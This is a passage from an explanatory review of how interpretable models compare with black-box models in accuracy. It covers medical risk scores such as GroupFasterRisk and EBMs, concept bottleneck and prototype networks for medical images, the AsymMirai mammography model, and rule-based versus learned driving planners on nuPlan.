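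Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, gave one of the clearest results. In the most recent Boston records, the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised levels (3 to 5 mg/dL) and fell sharply for those with much higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Sodium showed a similar reversal at 150 mEq/L in all three sets of records. Patients above 155 mEq/L died less often than comparable patients at 145, who were closer to the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the higher levels.

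Lengerich and colleagues suggest that giving these treatments earlier might save lives. Their curves justify investigating this but are weak evidence that it would work. Patients with very high creatinine may include people on long-term dialysis, who differ in many ways from people whose kidneys have just failed. The researchers say only prospective studies could establish the cause. Some irregularities also faded in the later records, where the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out, although one at 80 remained.

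These patterns are real features of the data, so an accurate model will learn them whether or not anyone can read it. The EBMs were about as accurate as neural networks and boosted trees on the pneumonia data. A doctor who knew that severe kidney failure is dangerous could see the error by reading the model, although being readable didn't prevent the model from learning it.

Additive models can also mislead people who read one curve at a time. In Şakiroğlu and Çolak's model, patients who had received more doses of medicine in the emergency department were more likely to need admission, but the curve for the number of different medicines sloped the other way. That second curve shows the effect of receiving more kinds of medicine among patients who are similar in the other inputs, including the total number of doses. Someone who looked only at that curve might conclude that sicker patients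 get fewer medicines. The curves also depend on which inputs the researchers include, because the model divides shared effects among related inputs.

### How an algorithm builds a point score

A point score replaces each curve with a few steps and each log-odds value with a whole number. Intensive care units have used such scores since the 1980s. Their designers typically chose inputs using statistical tests and expertise, fitted a logistic regression, and then converted the weights to points using various rules of thumb. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that chooses the inputs, fits the weights and assigns the points together.

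It first turns every measurement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure was 69 or less. It then fits a sparse logistic regression, in which most of the questions get a weight of zero and drop out. The user limits both the number of questions and the number of measurements they cover. Without the second limit, a score could use 30 questions about 30 different measurements, and a nurse would have to look up all 30.

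Next the algorithm removes one question from the best solution, tries others in its place, and keeps any version whose loss is within a margin the user chooses. This produces a pool of scores from the Rashomon set with nearly equal loss. A hospital that rarely measures bilirubin could pick a score that doesn't need it. Producing ten such scores with ten measurements each took about 17 minutes on a laptop, no longer than producing three.

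Finally, the algorithm rounds the weights. Rounding them directly would lose a lot of information, because weights of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.84 would all become 0 or 1. Multiplying them by six first gives roughly 2, 3 and 5, which keeps their proportions. GroupFasterRisk tries many multipliers and rounds one weight at a time, choosing the whole number that best preserves accuracy even if it isn't the nearest. AutoScore, an earlier method that scales the weights by the smallest one and rounds to the nearest whole number, was less accurate at every size Zhu and colleagues tested.

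Users can also require that points only rise or only fall as a measurement increases. Without this restriction, one score gave fewer points to patients with a Glasgow Coma Score of 3, the deepest level of unconsciousness, than to patients with slightly higher scores, partly because the training data contained few patients at 3. Restricting a few measurements this way slightly improved AUC at other hospitals, from 0.840 to 0.844 for the ten-measurement score. The restriction would also remove a reversal like the one for creatinine, but it can't yet handle measurements such as temperature, where both high and low values are dangerous.

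One of the published cards uses only five measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. An invented patient might score as follows:

| Measurement | Patient's value | Range on the card | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 20 | 15–23 | 2 |
| Lowest Glasgow Coma Score | 10 | 8–12 | 3 |
| Urine output (ml) | 800 | 661–943 | 5 |
| Lowest systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 75 | 69–81 | 2 |
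| Highest oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 90 | 365 or less | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **15** |

The card converts 15 points to a 15.7% risk of dying in hospital. If the patient had passed 2,000 ml of urine, that row would have given no points and the risk would have been 7.4%. A doctor who knows that the nurse forgot to record a bag of urine can therefore correct the estimate in seconds. However, the card scores in crude steps, so a patient with a urine output of 660 ml gets one more point than a patient with 662 ml, and that difference is an artefact of the card.

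### Results in intensive care

Zhu and colleagues trained their scores on about 30,000 patients at one Boston hospital and tested them on more than 100,000 at other US hospitals. This is a harder and more useful test than holding back some patients from the same hospital, since equipment, patients and habits all differ. They compared the scores with three established systems:

| Score | Measurements used | AUC at other hospitals |
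|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | 0.873 |

The ten-measurement score matched SAPS II, which uses 17. Going from 10 to 15 measurements gained 0.015, and going from 15 to 40 gained only another 0.005. APACHE IVa had the highest AUC but needs 142 variables. The researchers couldn't calculate it for the Boston patients because the reason for admission was hard to extract from the records.

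These systems are all point scores or statistical formulas, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital gives up by avoiding black boxes. Zhu and colleagues also trained several machine-learning models on the Boston data. Random forests had the highest AUC but used about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for the point scores. The researchers call their scores' accuracy comparable to that of black boxes, which is fair because the loss is small, but the scores were still less accurate than random forests.

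The study also shows why AUC is not enough. SAPS II ranked patients well at the other hospitals but predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred. GroupFasterRisk's predicted totals were much closer, but the researchers had recalibrated it, and not the older scores, on 2,000 patients from those hospitals. When they recalibrated all of them, SAPS II's predicted total was also about right. A hospital may therefore get much of the benefit of a new score by recalibrating its old one.

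Point scores also need enough data. When the researchers trained separate scores on patients with particular conditions, accuracy at other hospitals fell, probably because there were too few patients to learn from. For patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a 15-measurement score had an AUC of 0.720 when trained on about 3,500 sepsis patients, compared with 0.783 when trained on all the Boston patients.

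### Comparisons with black boxes

Şakiroğlu and Çolak provide the largest direct comparison. They used 387,407 visits to one Boston emergency department to predict which patients the hospital would admit, based on what staff knew two hours after arrival and without laboratory results. They trained the models on patients from earlier years and tested them on 77,481 visits by patients from 2017 to 2019. Together with the two tasks from Caruana and colleagues, this gives three comparisons between additive models and boosted trees, the strongest black box in each:

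| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Emergency admission | 0.7420 | 0.8168 | 0.8208 |

The emergency study has by far the largest gap between logistic regression and the other two models. One likely reason is that its logistic regression used the raw measurements, whereas experts had divided the pneumonia data into bands. For example, patients were more likely to need admission if their pulse pressure (the difference between the two blood pressure readings) was below 30 or above 60, and a single straight line can't represent that pattern. The EBM closes 95% of the 0.079 gap between logistic regression and boosted trees, but a study that compared only those two models might have concluded that the task needs a black box.

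Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, looked for the same pattern outside medicine as well. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning all the models extensively over 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This is good evidence against a general rule that black-box models are more accurate, but it doesn't imply that a GAM will match the best black box on every dataset.

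*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and included no black boxes. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked clearly first on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price. On the 79 where the task was to choose between two classes, which is more like predicting whether a patient will die, EBMs were only slightly ahead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tried to predict which method would do best from a dataset's size, balance and other properties, but for two-class tasks they mostly failed. A hospital therefore has little choice but to try several methods on its own data.

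Billa and colleagues also provide some evidence against Rudin's argument that Breiman's single trees did badly because of the old algorithm that built them. In their comparison, the traditional algorithm was only slightly more accurate than a modern one that searches for optimal sparse trees. The modern algorithm also aims to keep trees small, so it could still be worthwhile at similar accuracy, but these results make it hard to attribute much of the gap between trees and forests to the old algorithm. Additive models are stronger evidence for her position.

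### Newer black boxes

Interpretable models now have stronger competitors than boosted trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard for models that work on tables, which started with 51 datasets and 16 models, including EBMs. The best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees when they had enough computing time, and systems combining many different models did best overall. On small datasets, tabular foundation models dominated.

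A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many other tables. A hospital gives it the records and outcomes of past patients, along with a new patient's record, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. The model TabPFNv2 accepted up to 10,000 training rows, so it could have taken all 9,847 patients in the pneumonia training set. Because small medical datasets are common, tabular foundation models are serious rivals to interpretable models. But they are black boxes, with no age curve that a doctor could inspect or redraw.

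However, the leaderboard shows little about how much more accurate one model is than another. It ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for every loss. Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A black box that beat an EBM on ten datasets out of eleven and lost on the other would lead by about 400 points, whether it won by 0.004 AUC each time or by 0.05. With the smaller margin, the two models would be almost equally accurate on most of the datasets.

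Erickson and colleagues also excluded datasets with features typical of hospital data, such as rows that belong to groups (repeated visits by one patient, for example), time dependence, or conditions that change between training and use. These restrictions make the comparison cleaner, and the researchers plan to cover such cases later. But a hospital will use its model on next year's patients, after a new treatment or laboratory machine has arrived. A leaderboard win on shuffled rows doesn't establish that a foundation model would beat an EBM or a point score on those patients. A hospital would have to test all three on patients from a later period, as Şakiroğlu and Çolak did, and preferably at another site.

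### When a small gap matters

The same AUC gap of 0.01 can affect patients very differently. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die. Pairing each of them with each of the 900 survivors gives 90,000 pairs, so a gap of 0.01 means that the better model ranks 900 more pairs correctly. It might rank each of the 100 patients who die above nine more survivors. Few of them would cross a threshold for treatment, so hardly anyone's care would change. Or it might rank 99 of them the same as the other model does and move one from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top, which might save the life of a patient who had looked completely safe.

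To tell these cases apart, researchers need to count decisions at the threshold doctors will use. At one threshold in the emergency study, the EBM correctly flagged 25,343 of the 31,388 patients whom the hospital admitted, missed 6,045 and wrongly flagged 16,091 others. Şakiroğlu and Çolak report these counts only for the EBM, so their paper doesn't show how many of the missed patients boosted trees would have caught. The difference in AUC was statistically significant, so it is probably real, but with 77,481 visits even a very small difference would be significant, so the result doesn't show whether the difference matters.

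The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice between these two models, whose AUCs differed by 0.004. Removing the records of medicines given in the emergency department lowered the EBM's AUC by 0.007, and using only what staff knew on arrival lowered it by 0.012. Şakiroğlu and Çolak also cite a study by Kishore and colleagues that reached an AUC of at least 0.93 on arrival, using boosted trees with keywords from doctors' notes, social data and pathology results. The patients were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a hospital that wants better predictions should probably look for better information first. Interpretable models have a limit here, since a GAM can only use notes after someone has turned them into columns.

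The outcome that a model predicts can matter even more. The emergency models predict whether doctors admitted a patient, and the doctors may have been wrong. If they tended to send home young women with heart attacks, a model that reproduced this pattern would get a higher AUC than one that identified the heart attacks. The records don't include what happened to patients after they went home, so the study can't detect such errors.

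Benchmarks also tend to use tidier data than hospitals have. Billa and colleagues deleted incomplete columns and rows, and excluded datasets that would have lost too much data, because many interpretable methods can't handle missing values. In hospital records, a missing value is often informative. In the pneumonia data, patients had a lower risk of death if no one had measured their blood urea nitrogen, probably because they looked healthy enough not to need the test. A model can use this to predict risk, but its predictions may become less accurate when the hospital starts testing everyone.

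Making a model safer can lower its measured accuracy. If a doctor deletes the asthma term from the pneumonia model, its AUC on held-out patients will probably fall slightly, because the held-out patients with asthma also went to intensive care and survived. Predicting low risk for these patients improves the AUC, but it would be dangerous if a hospital used that prediction to decide whom to send home.

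## Accuracy of interpretable networks on medical images

Interpretable networks for medical images are usually somewhat less accurate than strong black boxes. When researchers simplified a leading model of breast cancer risk, its AUC fell by about 0.05. Standard interpretable designs were one or two percentage points less accurate on skin, ultrasound and retina images. Some newer interpretable networks are more accurate than strong black boxes, but a doctor can follow less of their calculation than in the standard designs.

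Images are harder for interpretable models than patient records because a pixel, unlike a column such as age, has no fixed meaning. The same pixel in a chest X-ray may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, so an additive model's curve for it would be meaningless to a doctor, and even a small image of 299 by 299 pixels would need 89,401 curves. The model first has to turn pixels into features that people can recognise, such as an enlarged heart or a mass with spiky edges. Researchers use a neural network for this step, which is a black box, so only the steps after it are readable.

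### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named findings and then decides from those findings alone. For a chest X-ray, it works like this:

1. A neural network takes in the image and gives each finding on a fixed list a probability, such as 0.9 for an enlarged heart.
2. A simpler model, often a weighted sum, turns these probabilities into a diagnosis. It has no access to the image.
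3. A clinician who disagrees with a finding can overwrite it, and the simpler model recalculates the diagnosis.

The network needs training images with labelled findings, and having radiologists label them is expensive. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) instead took the labels from written reports on 40,083 X-rays, using a radiologist's lists of phrases. Their model has 11 findings and six outputs: five conditions and "no relevant finding". A radiologist also specified which findings each condition can cause, linking an enlarged heart, for example, only to heart failure.

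Their second stage starts from the idea that diseases cause findings. The probability of a finding, given the diseases a patient has, is

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π(1 − ηⱼ)

Here λ is the chance that the finding appears without any of the diseases, ηⱼ is the chance that disease j produces it, and Π multiplies the terms for all the diseases the patient has. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer diseases from findings.

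Suppose that 10% of patients have heart failure, that it enlarges the heart with probability 0.7, and that λ is 0.1. An enlarged heart then appears in 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 73% of patients with heart failure and 10% of the others. If the network reports an enlarged heart, the probability of heart failure is 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.090), or about 45%. A radiologist may notice that the heart only looks large because the patient didn't breathe in fully. If she deletes the finding, the probability drops to about 3%.

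A doctor can correct a wrong finding, but she can't see why the network made the error, so she can't tell which other patients it will get wrong. The model also can't use anything that isn't on its list of findings.

### Concept leakage

A finding's score can carry information beyond whether the finding is present, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network gives "opacities" (white patches in the lung) a score of 0.9 when pneumonia causes them and 0.7 when heart failure does. A doctor would read both scores as "opacities present". But the second stage can learn to use the difference to distinguish the two diseases, so the diagnosis no longer depends only on the finding that the doctor sees.

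Leakage can occur even when the findings are accurate, as in the example, where both scores are correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as a score that carries more information about the diagnosis than the true finding does. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by its effect on accuracy. If the best possible use of the true findings would give 85% accuracy and a model reaches 88%, the extra three points must come from other information. When a model relies on leakage, a clinician's corrections can make it less accurate. For example, changing 0.7 to 1 because the opacities are certainly there would erase the hidden signal for heart failure.

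Another test scrambles the concepts so that their names mean nothing. A model whose predictions depend only on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% on a dataset with ten kinds of photograph. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this kind of test to a widely used design that takes its concepts from a language model, and found strong leakage there but no sign of it in the paper's own model. The test images were everyday photographs, but the leakage came from using continuous scores, as many medical models also do.

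Rounding each score to yes or no leaves less room for hidden information. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that works through yes-or-no questions about an image one at a time, favours those it can answer confidently, and stops once its diagnosis is stable. On one set of skin images, it used about 24 of 38 questions and its diagnoses were right 90.4% of the time. But the network that answered the questions had an average AUC of only 0.71 on those images, so a doctor who checked the answers would find many mistakes.

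### Prototype networks

A prototype network, like the one that recognised a sparrow by its head, throat and feathers, needs no list of findings. For a mass on a mammogram, the steps are:

1. A neural network divides the image into a grid and describes each region with a list of numbers.
2. The model measures how close each region's numbers are to those of each prototype, a stored part of a training image.
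3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the image.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each diagnosis.

If the best match to a spiky cancerous mass scores 0.9 and has a weight of 2, it adds 1.8 to the score for "malignant". If the match to a smooth harmless mass scores 0.3 and has the same weight, it adds 0.6 to the score for "benign", so the model predicts "malignant". A radiologist can see both pairs of matched image parts and check the sum.

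The similarity score is harder to check. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, points out that a high score doesn't show whether two parts match in colour or shape. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports an experiment where carefully designed noise led the network to match a bird's head to another bird's stomach. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,984 pairs of prototypes and matching regions, and found the pairs conceptually close in only 40% of cases for ProtoPNet, the best-known design, and 43% for the best method tested.

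The people in that experiment weren't judging medical scans, and a radiologist might see similarities that other people miss. But in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a review of 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn that a prototype can be based on a text marker on an X-ray or a coloured sticker on the skin. The box that marks a region on the screen can also mislead, because the numbers that describe the region often depend on pixels outside it.

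Developers can reduce these problems. One mammogram network used outlines of the relevant tissue during training and penalised prototypes that matched healthy areas. Another network lets a person switch off a bad prototype by setting its weight to zero. Both methods need experts' time, and the second works only after someone notices that a prototype is bad.

### Five levels of evidence for prototypes

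Le and colleagues propose five questions for testing a prototype explanation:

1. If the model also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, how much does its prediction change when researchers switch the prototypes off?
2. Does a prototype's similarity score fall when researchers remove the highlighted region?
3. Does the prediction change when they remove the prototype?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
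5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A prototype might respond to exactly the region shown on the screen but have almost no weight in the diagnosis. Another might strongly influence the diagnosis but mean nothing to a radiologist.

The reviewers examined 101 studies in detail, and 26 of them had models that explain predictions with image parts or whole cases. Only four of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. One checked whether the highlighted region drove the similarity score, and three checked what drove the prediction. No study did both, so none answered all five questions. Many of the others showed a few hand-picked images. One measured whether the highlighted regions overlapped with lesions that experts had marked, which tests a prototype's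 location but not its meaning. Only one study, on fetal ultrasound, compared clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations.

The main reason to accept a less accurate prototype network is that its explanation is part of the calculation. This is true of the weighted sum, but a doctor relies on the pictures, and it is a serious gap that few researchers have tested whether the pictures show what the network compared.

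### Mirai and AsymMirai

The best-documented comparison for images concerns Mirai, a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. Its developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients, and it remained accurate in tests at seven hospitals on three continents. One network extracts features from each of four images (two views of each breast), and a transformer combines them into a risk for each year.

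Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, first gave Mirai images in which one breast was a mirrored copy of the other. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention, so it was relying heavily on differences between the left and right breast.

They then built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first network and replaces the transformer with a short calculation. For each view, it compares the features of the two breasts at each location and finds the window, covering 1/25 of the image, where they differ most. The risk score is the average of the largest differences in the two views. A red box around each window shows the radiologist the tissue that produced the score, whereas a post-hoc heat map only estimates which regions mattered.

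The study used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients in EMBED, a collection from Emory University. The accuracy figures come from a part of it with 16,314 patients:

| Cancer within | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar, which is generous given that AsymMirai lost about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing at five years. The true loss of accuracy may be larger, because the researchers trained AsymMirai on other patients from EMBED, while Mirai's developers trained Mirai on data from elsewhere. For women under 50, however, the two models' five-year AUCs were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.66.

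AsymMirai kept most of Mirai's ability to rank women by risk, but it does not explain Mirai. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so the two scores share only about half of their variation. When their scores for a woman differ, AsymMirai can't explain Mirai's score.

The red box helps people notice some errors. AsymMirai gave one woman without cancer a high score because her breast was badly positioned in one image, and a radiologist could see that the box was in the wrong place. Mirai also rated her risk as high, but it produced only a number.

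The box shows where the breasts differ but not how, because the first network is still opaque and its features have no names. The difference might be a denser patch of tissue, a harmless calcification or a fold of skin. AsymMirai's readable last step also didn't correct the weaknesses it inherited from the first network. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, and Mirai had a similar gap (0.69 and 0.77). Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to Mirai's training data, of which less than 4% came from African American patients.

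The study's model reached a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients whose red box stayed in nearly the same place from one mammogram to the next. This suggests that a doctor could learn when to trust the model, which Mirai's score alone doesn't allow. But the evidence is thin, because only five women developed cancer in the larger group of 549 with such stable boxes, and the researchers chose the cutoff for "nearly the same place" after seeing where accuracy improved.

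*Mammo-FM* (2025) tries to improve the opaque part of both models by replacing the first network with a newer one trained on mammograms and their written reports. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) leaves Mirai unchanged and explains it post hoc, by searching many images for patterns associated with its high scores.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

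Several recent interpretable networks, including the chest X-ray model from Rafferty and colleagues, have scored higher than the black boxes in the same study. Two others, in *MVP-CBM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026), name visual criteria such as an irregular border. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) used phrases from radiology reports to predict, from CT scans, the diagnoses in patients' records.

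| Study | Task and measure | Interpretable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafferty and colleagues | Chest X-ray, six labels (AUC) | 0.797 | 0.683 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chest X-ray, collapsed lung (balanced accuracy) | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Skin lesions (balanced accuracy) | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| Khan and colleagues | Skin lesions (accuracy) | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | CT, 221 diagnoses (AUC) | 0.709 | 0.662 |

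Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for each class, so a model can't score well just by getting the common classes right.

The largest gap in the table comes from a comparison with the weakest baseline. Rafferty and colleagues compared their model with InceptionV3, an image network from 2015. Their model uses the same network for its first stage, but it was also trained on labels for 11 findings, which the black box did not receive. One of those findings is "infection", which is close to a diagnosis of pneumonia. The result is good evidence that extra labels and a radiologist's knowledge help an old network, but it provides little evidence about the best black boxes.

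Wang and colleagues built their model on BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, and compared it with general-purpose image networks fine-tuned for each task. They tested BiomedCLIP itself only without fine-tuning, so some of their model's advantage may come from BiomedCLIP's medical training. Their model led by half a percentage point on skin lesions, less than the typical variation between training runs, and its balanced accuracy on retina images was slightly lower than that of the best black box.

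Khan and colleagues also started from BiomedCLIP, but made a fairer comparison by including a fine-tuned version of it as a baseline. Their model beat this baseline on skin, breast ultrasound and retina images. However, for each criterion, such as "border irregularity", the model passes on a long list of numbers rather than one score that a dermatologist could read and correct. It also mixes in information from the other criteria before deciding. This leaves a lot of room for leakage, and the researchers have not yet added expert-checked criterion labels.

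In the same study, simpler designs (an ordinary concept bottleneck model and ProtoPNet) were between 0.9 and 1.8 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuned BiomedCLIP on all three kinds of image. These figures are probably the most useful for someone who wants a calculation that a doctor can follow, but the datasets are small. The breast ultrasound collection has 780 images, so one percentage point is fewer than eight images.

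Named findings can also reveal that a model is accurate for bad reasons. Wu and colleagues found that one phrase about calcified arteries was the top-ranked observation for 20 different diagnoses, including urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcification is more common in older people, so the model may have been using it as a sign of age. For 86 diagnoses, the researchers then limited the model to observations that clinicians considered relevant. The average AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.751, so removing the irrelevant evidence did not reduce accuracy.

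An interpretable model's high score may also depend little on most of the findings it uses. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) tested models that predicted whether lung nodules were cancerous from their size and several features that radiologists use. The models scored higher than black-box versions that were not given the size measurement, but about the same as nodule size alone.

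The accuracy gap between interpretable networks and black boxes is probably shrinking, but these studies can't establish a trend because they use different datasets and baselines. Part of the improvement in interpretable networks comes from better pretrained networks, which also make black boxes more accurate. Le and colleagues recommend comparing each interpretable model with the same network without its interpretable layer, using the same training data and amount of computation. They also found that only four of the 26 studies with prototype explanations tested their models on data from a source not used in training, so most of these models' accuracy at other hospitals is unknown.

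## Performance of interpretable planners in driving

In simulators that supply the exact position of every road user, planners with hand-written rules score about as well as the best learned planners, and systems that combine the two score highest. There is less evidence about cars that rely on camera images. In one careful comparison, a readable planner drove better than the learned planner it replaced, but a newer learned system scored higher than both.

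A rule-based planner is interpretable because an engineer can list the paths it evaluated and see why it selected one. This doesn't make the whole car interpretable, because neural networks usually detect the cars and pedestrians in the images.

### One pedestrian in three designs

Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van as a car is passing it. The car stops a metre short of her, and an engineer wants to know why it didn't brake sooner.

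In a modular driving system, the engineer can check three logs:

1. The perception log shows when the woman first appeared in the list of detected objects. If she was visible to the camera for most of a second before that, perception caused the delay.
2. The prediction log shows the forecast of her movements. The software may have detected her in time but predicted that she would wait beside the van.
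3. The planning log shows the candidate paths and their scores. Braking may have lost to a path that kept up the car's speed.

The logs tell the engineer which stage failed, but not why, if that stage is a neural network.

With a plain end-to-end driving model, the engineer has only the images and the planned path. She can erase the woman from the images, run the model again and see whether the path changes. But if it doesn't, the engineer can't tell whether the network failed to detect the woman or predicted that she would wait.

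Many end-to-end models therefore have extra outputs that people can read. UniAD, a well-known 2023 model, produces object tracks, forecasts of their movement and a map of the road. Its planner takes in the internal features behind these outputs, as Look explains in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026). The screen could show the woman in the right place while the path depended on something else, much as a concept score can carry information that a doctor doesn't see. UniAD's last step does use a readable output, pushing the path away from areas where the model predicts other vehicles will be.

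A vision-language-action model (VLA) might add the sentence "Slow down for the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van" to its planned path. If something goes wrong and the sentence mentions only the van, the engineer has a clue about the cause. The order of the outputs matters because a reason completed after the path can't have determined it, so it is closer to a post-hoc explanation. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write the reason first and then generate the path. *Efficient and Explainable End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Masked Vision-Language-Action Diffusion* (Zhang, Gagvani et al., 2026) describes a model that gives priority to the path so that the car can react quickly.

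### The nuPlan result of 2023

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. It gives each planner a detailed map and the true position and speed of everything nearby, and scores the driving from 0 to 100. An at-fault collision usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenarios. They ran closed-loop tests both with traffic that replays its recorded movements and with traffic that reacts to the car:

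| Planner | Type | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 50 | 54 | 86 |

IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula more than 20 years old for following the vehicle in front:

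acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the gap it should keep. The exponent δ controls how soon the car eases off as it approaches its target speed. When a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and s* = 10 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m accelerates at 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 8 m, the car brakes at 0.76 m/s².

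PDM-Closed builds on this formula:

1. It finds the centre line of the lanes along the route.
2. It assumes that everyone else will keep moving at their current speed and in their current direction.
3. It uses IDM to create 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three positions: on the centre line and a metre to either side.
4. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and scores it for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort.
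5. It picks the highest score, but brakes hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

An engineer can read all 15 scores, and this planner beat the best learned one in the study by about 20 points. Its open-loop score was poor because open-loop tests reward a planner for matching the human driver. In one scenario, IDM drove safely in a different lane from the human's, which lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors built up in the closed-loop test until it left the road. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it received no information about other road users. Its score would have been the same if the woman behind the van had been missing from its data, so an open-loop score is weak evidence of safe driving.

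The result refuted the common belief that rules can't cope with varied real traffic, but PDM-Closed benefited from scoring that closely resembles the benchmark's own and from perfect information about the road. The reacting traffic follows IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may favour planners based on the same formula. That can't be the main reason for PDM-Closed's lead, because it did equally well with replayed traffic. It couldn't change lanes, which was a serious weakness.

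### Rule-based, learned and hybrid planners since then

Learned planners have since caught up on these scenarios. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, list newer scores on the same 1,118 scenarios, along with scores on interPlan, a benchmark of unusual scenes where the car has to interact with others:

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
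| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW, which learned by trial and error in simulation and has no added rules, scores higher than PDM-Closed, so the large gap of 2023 no longer exists. The hybrids, which add rules to a learned planner, lead on all three tests.

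Rule-based planners still do well in unusual scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested planners in simulated roadworks, where the rule-based PDM-Closed outscored every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points with replayed traffic. A hybrid again did best in these tests. Rule-based planners have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents one that can replan its route as it drives, and reports that it significantly outperforms PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

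The choice of simulated traffic can reverse the ranking of two planners. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based traffic with vehicles controlled by a learned model, which moved more like recorded vehicles. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed still scored higher, 90.6 to 88.5.

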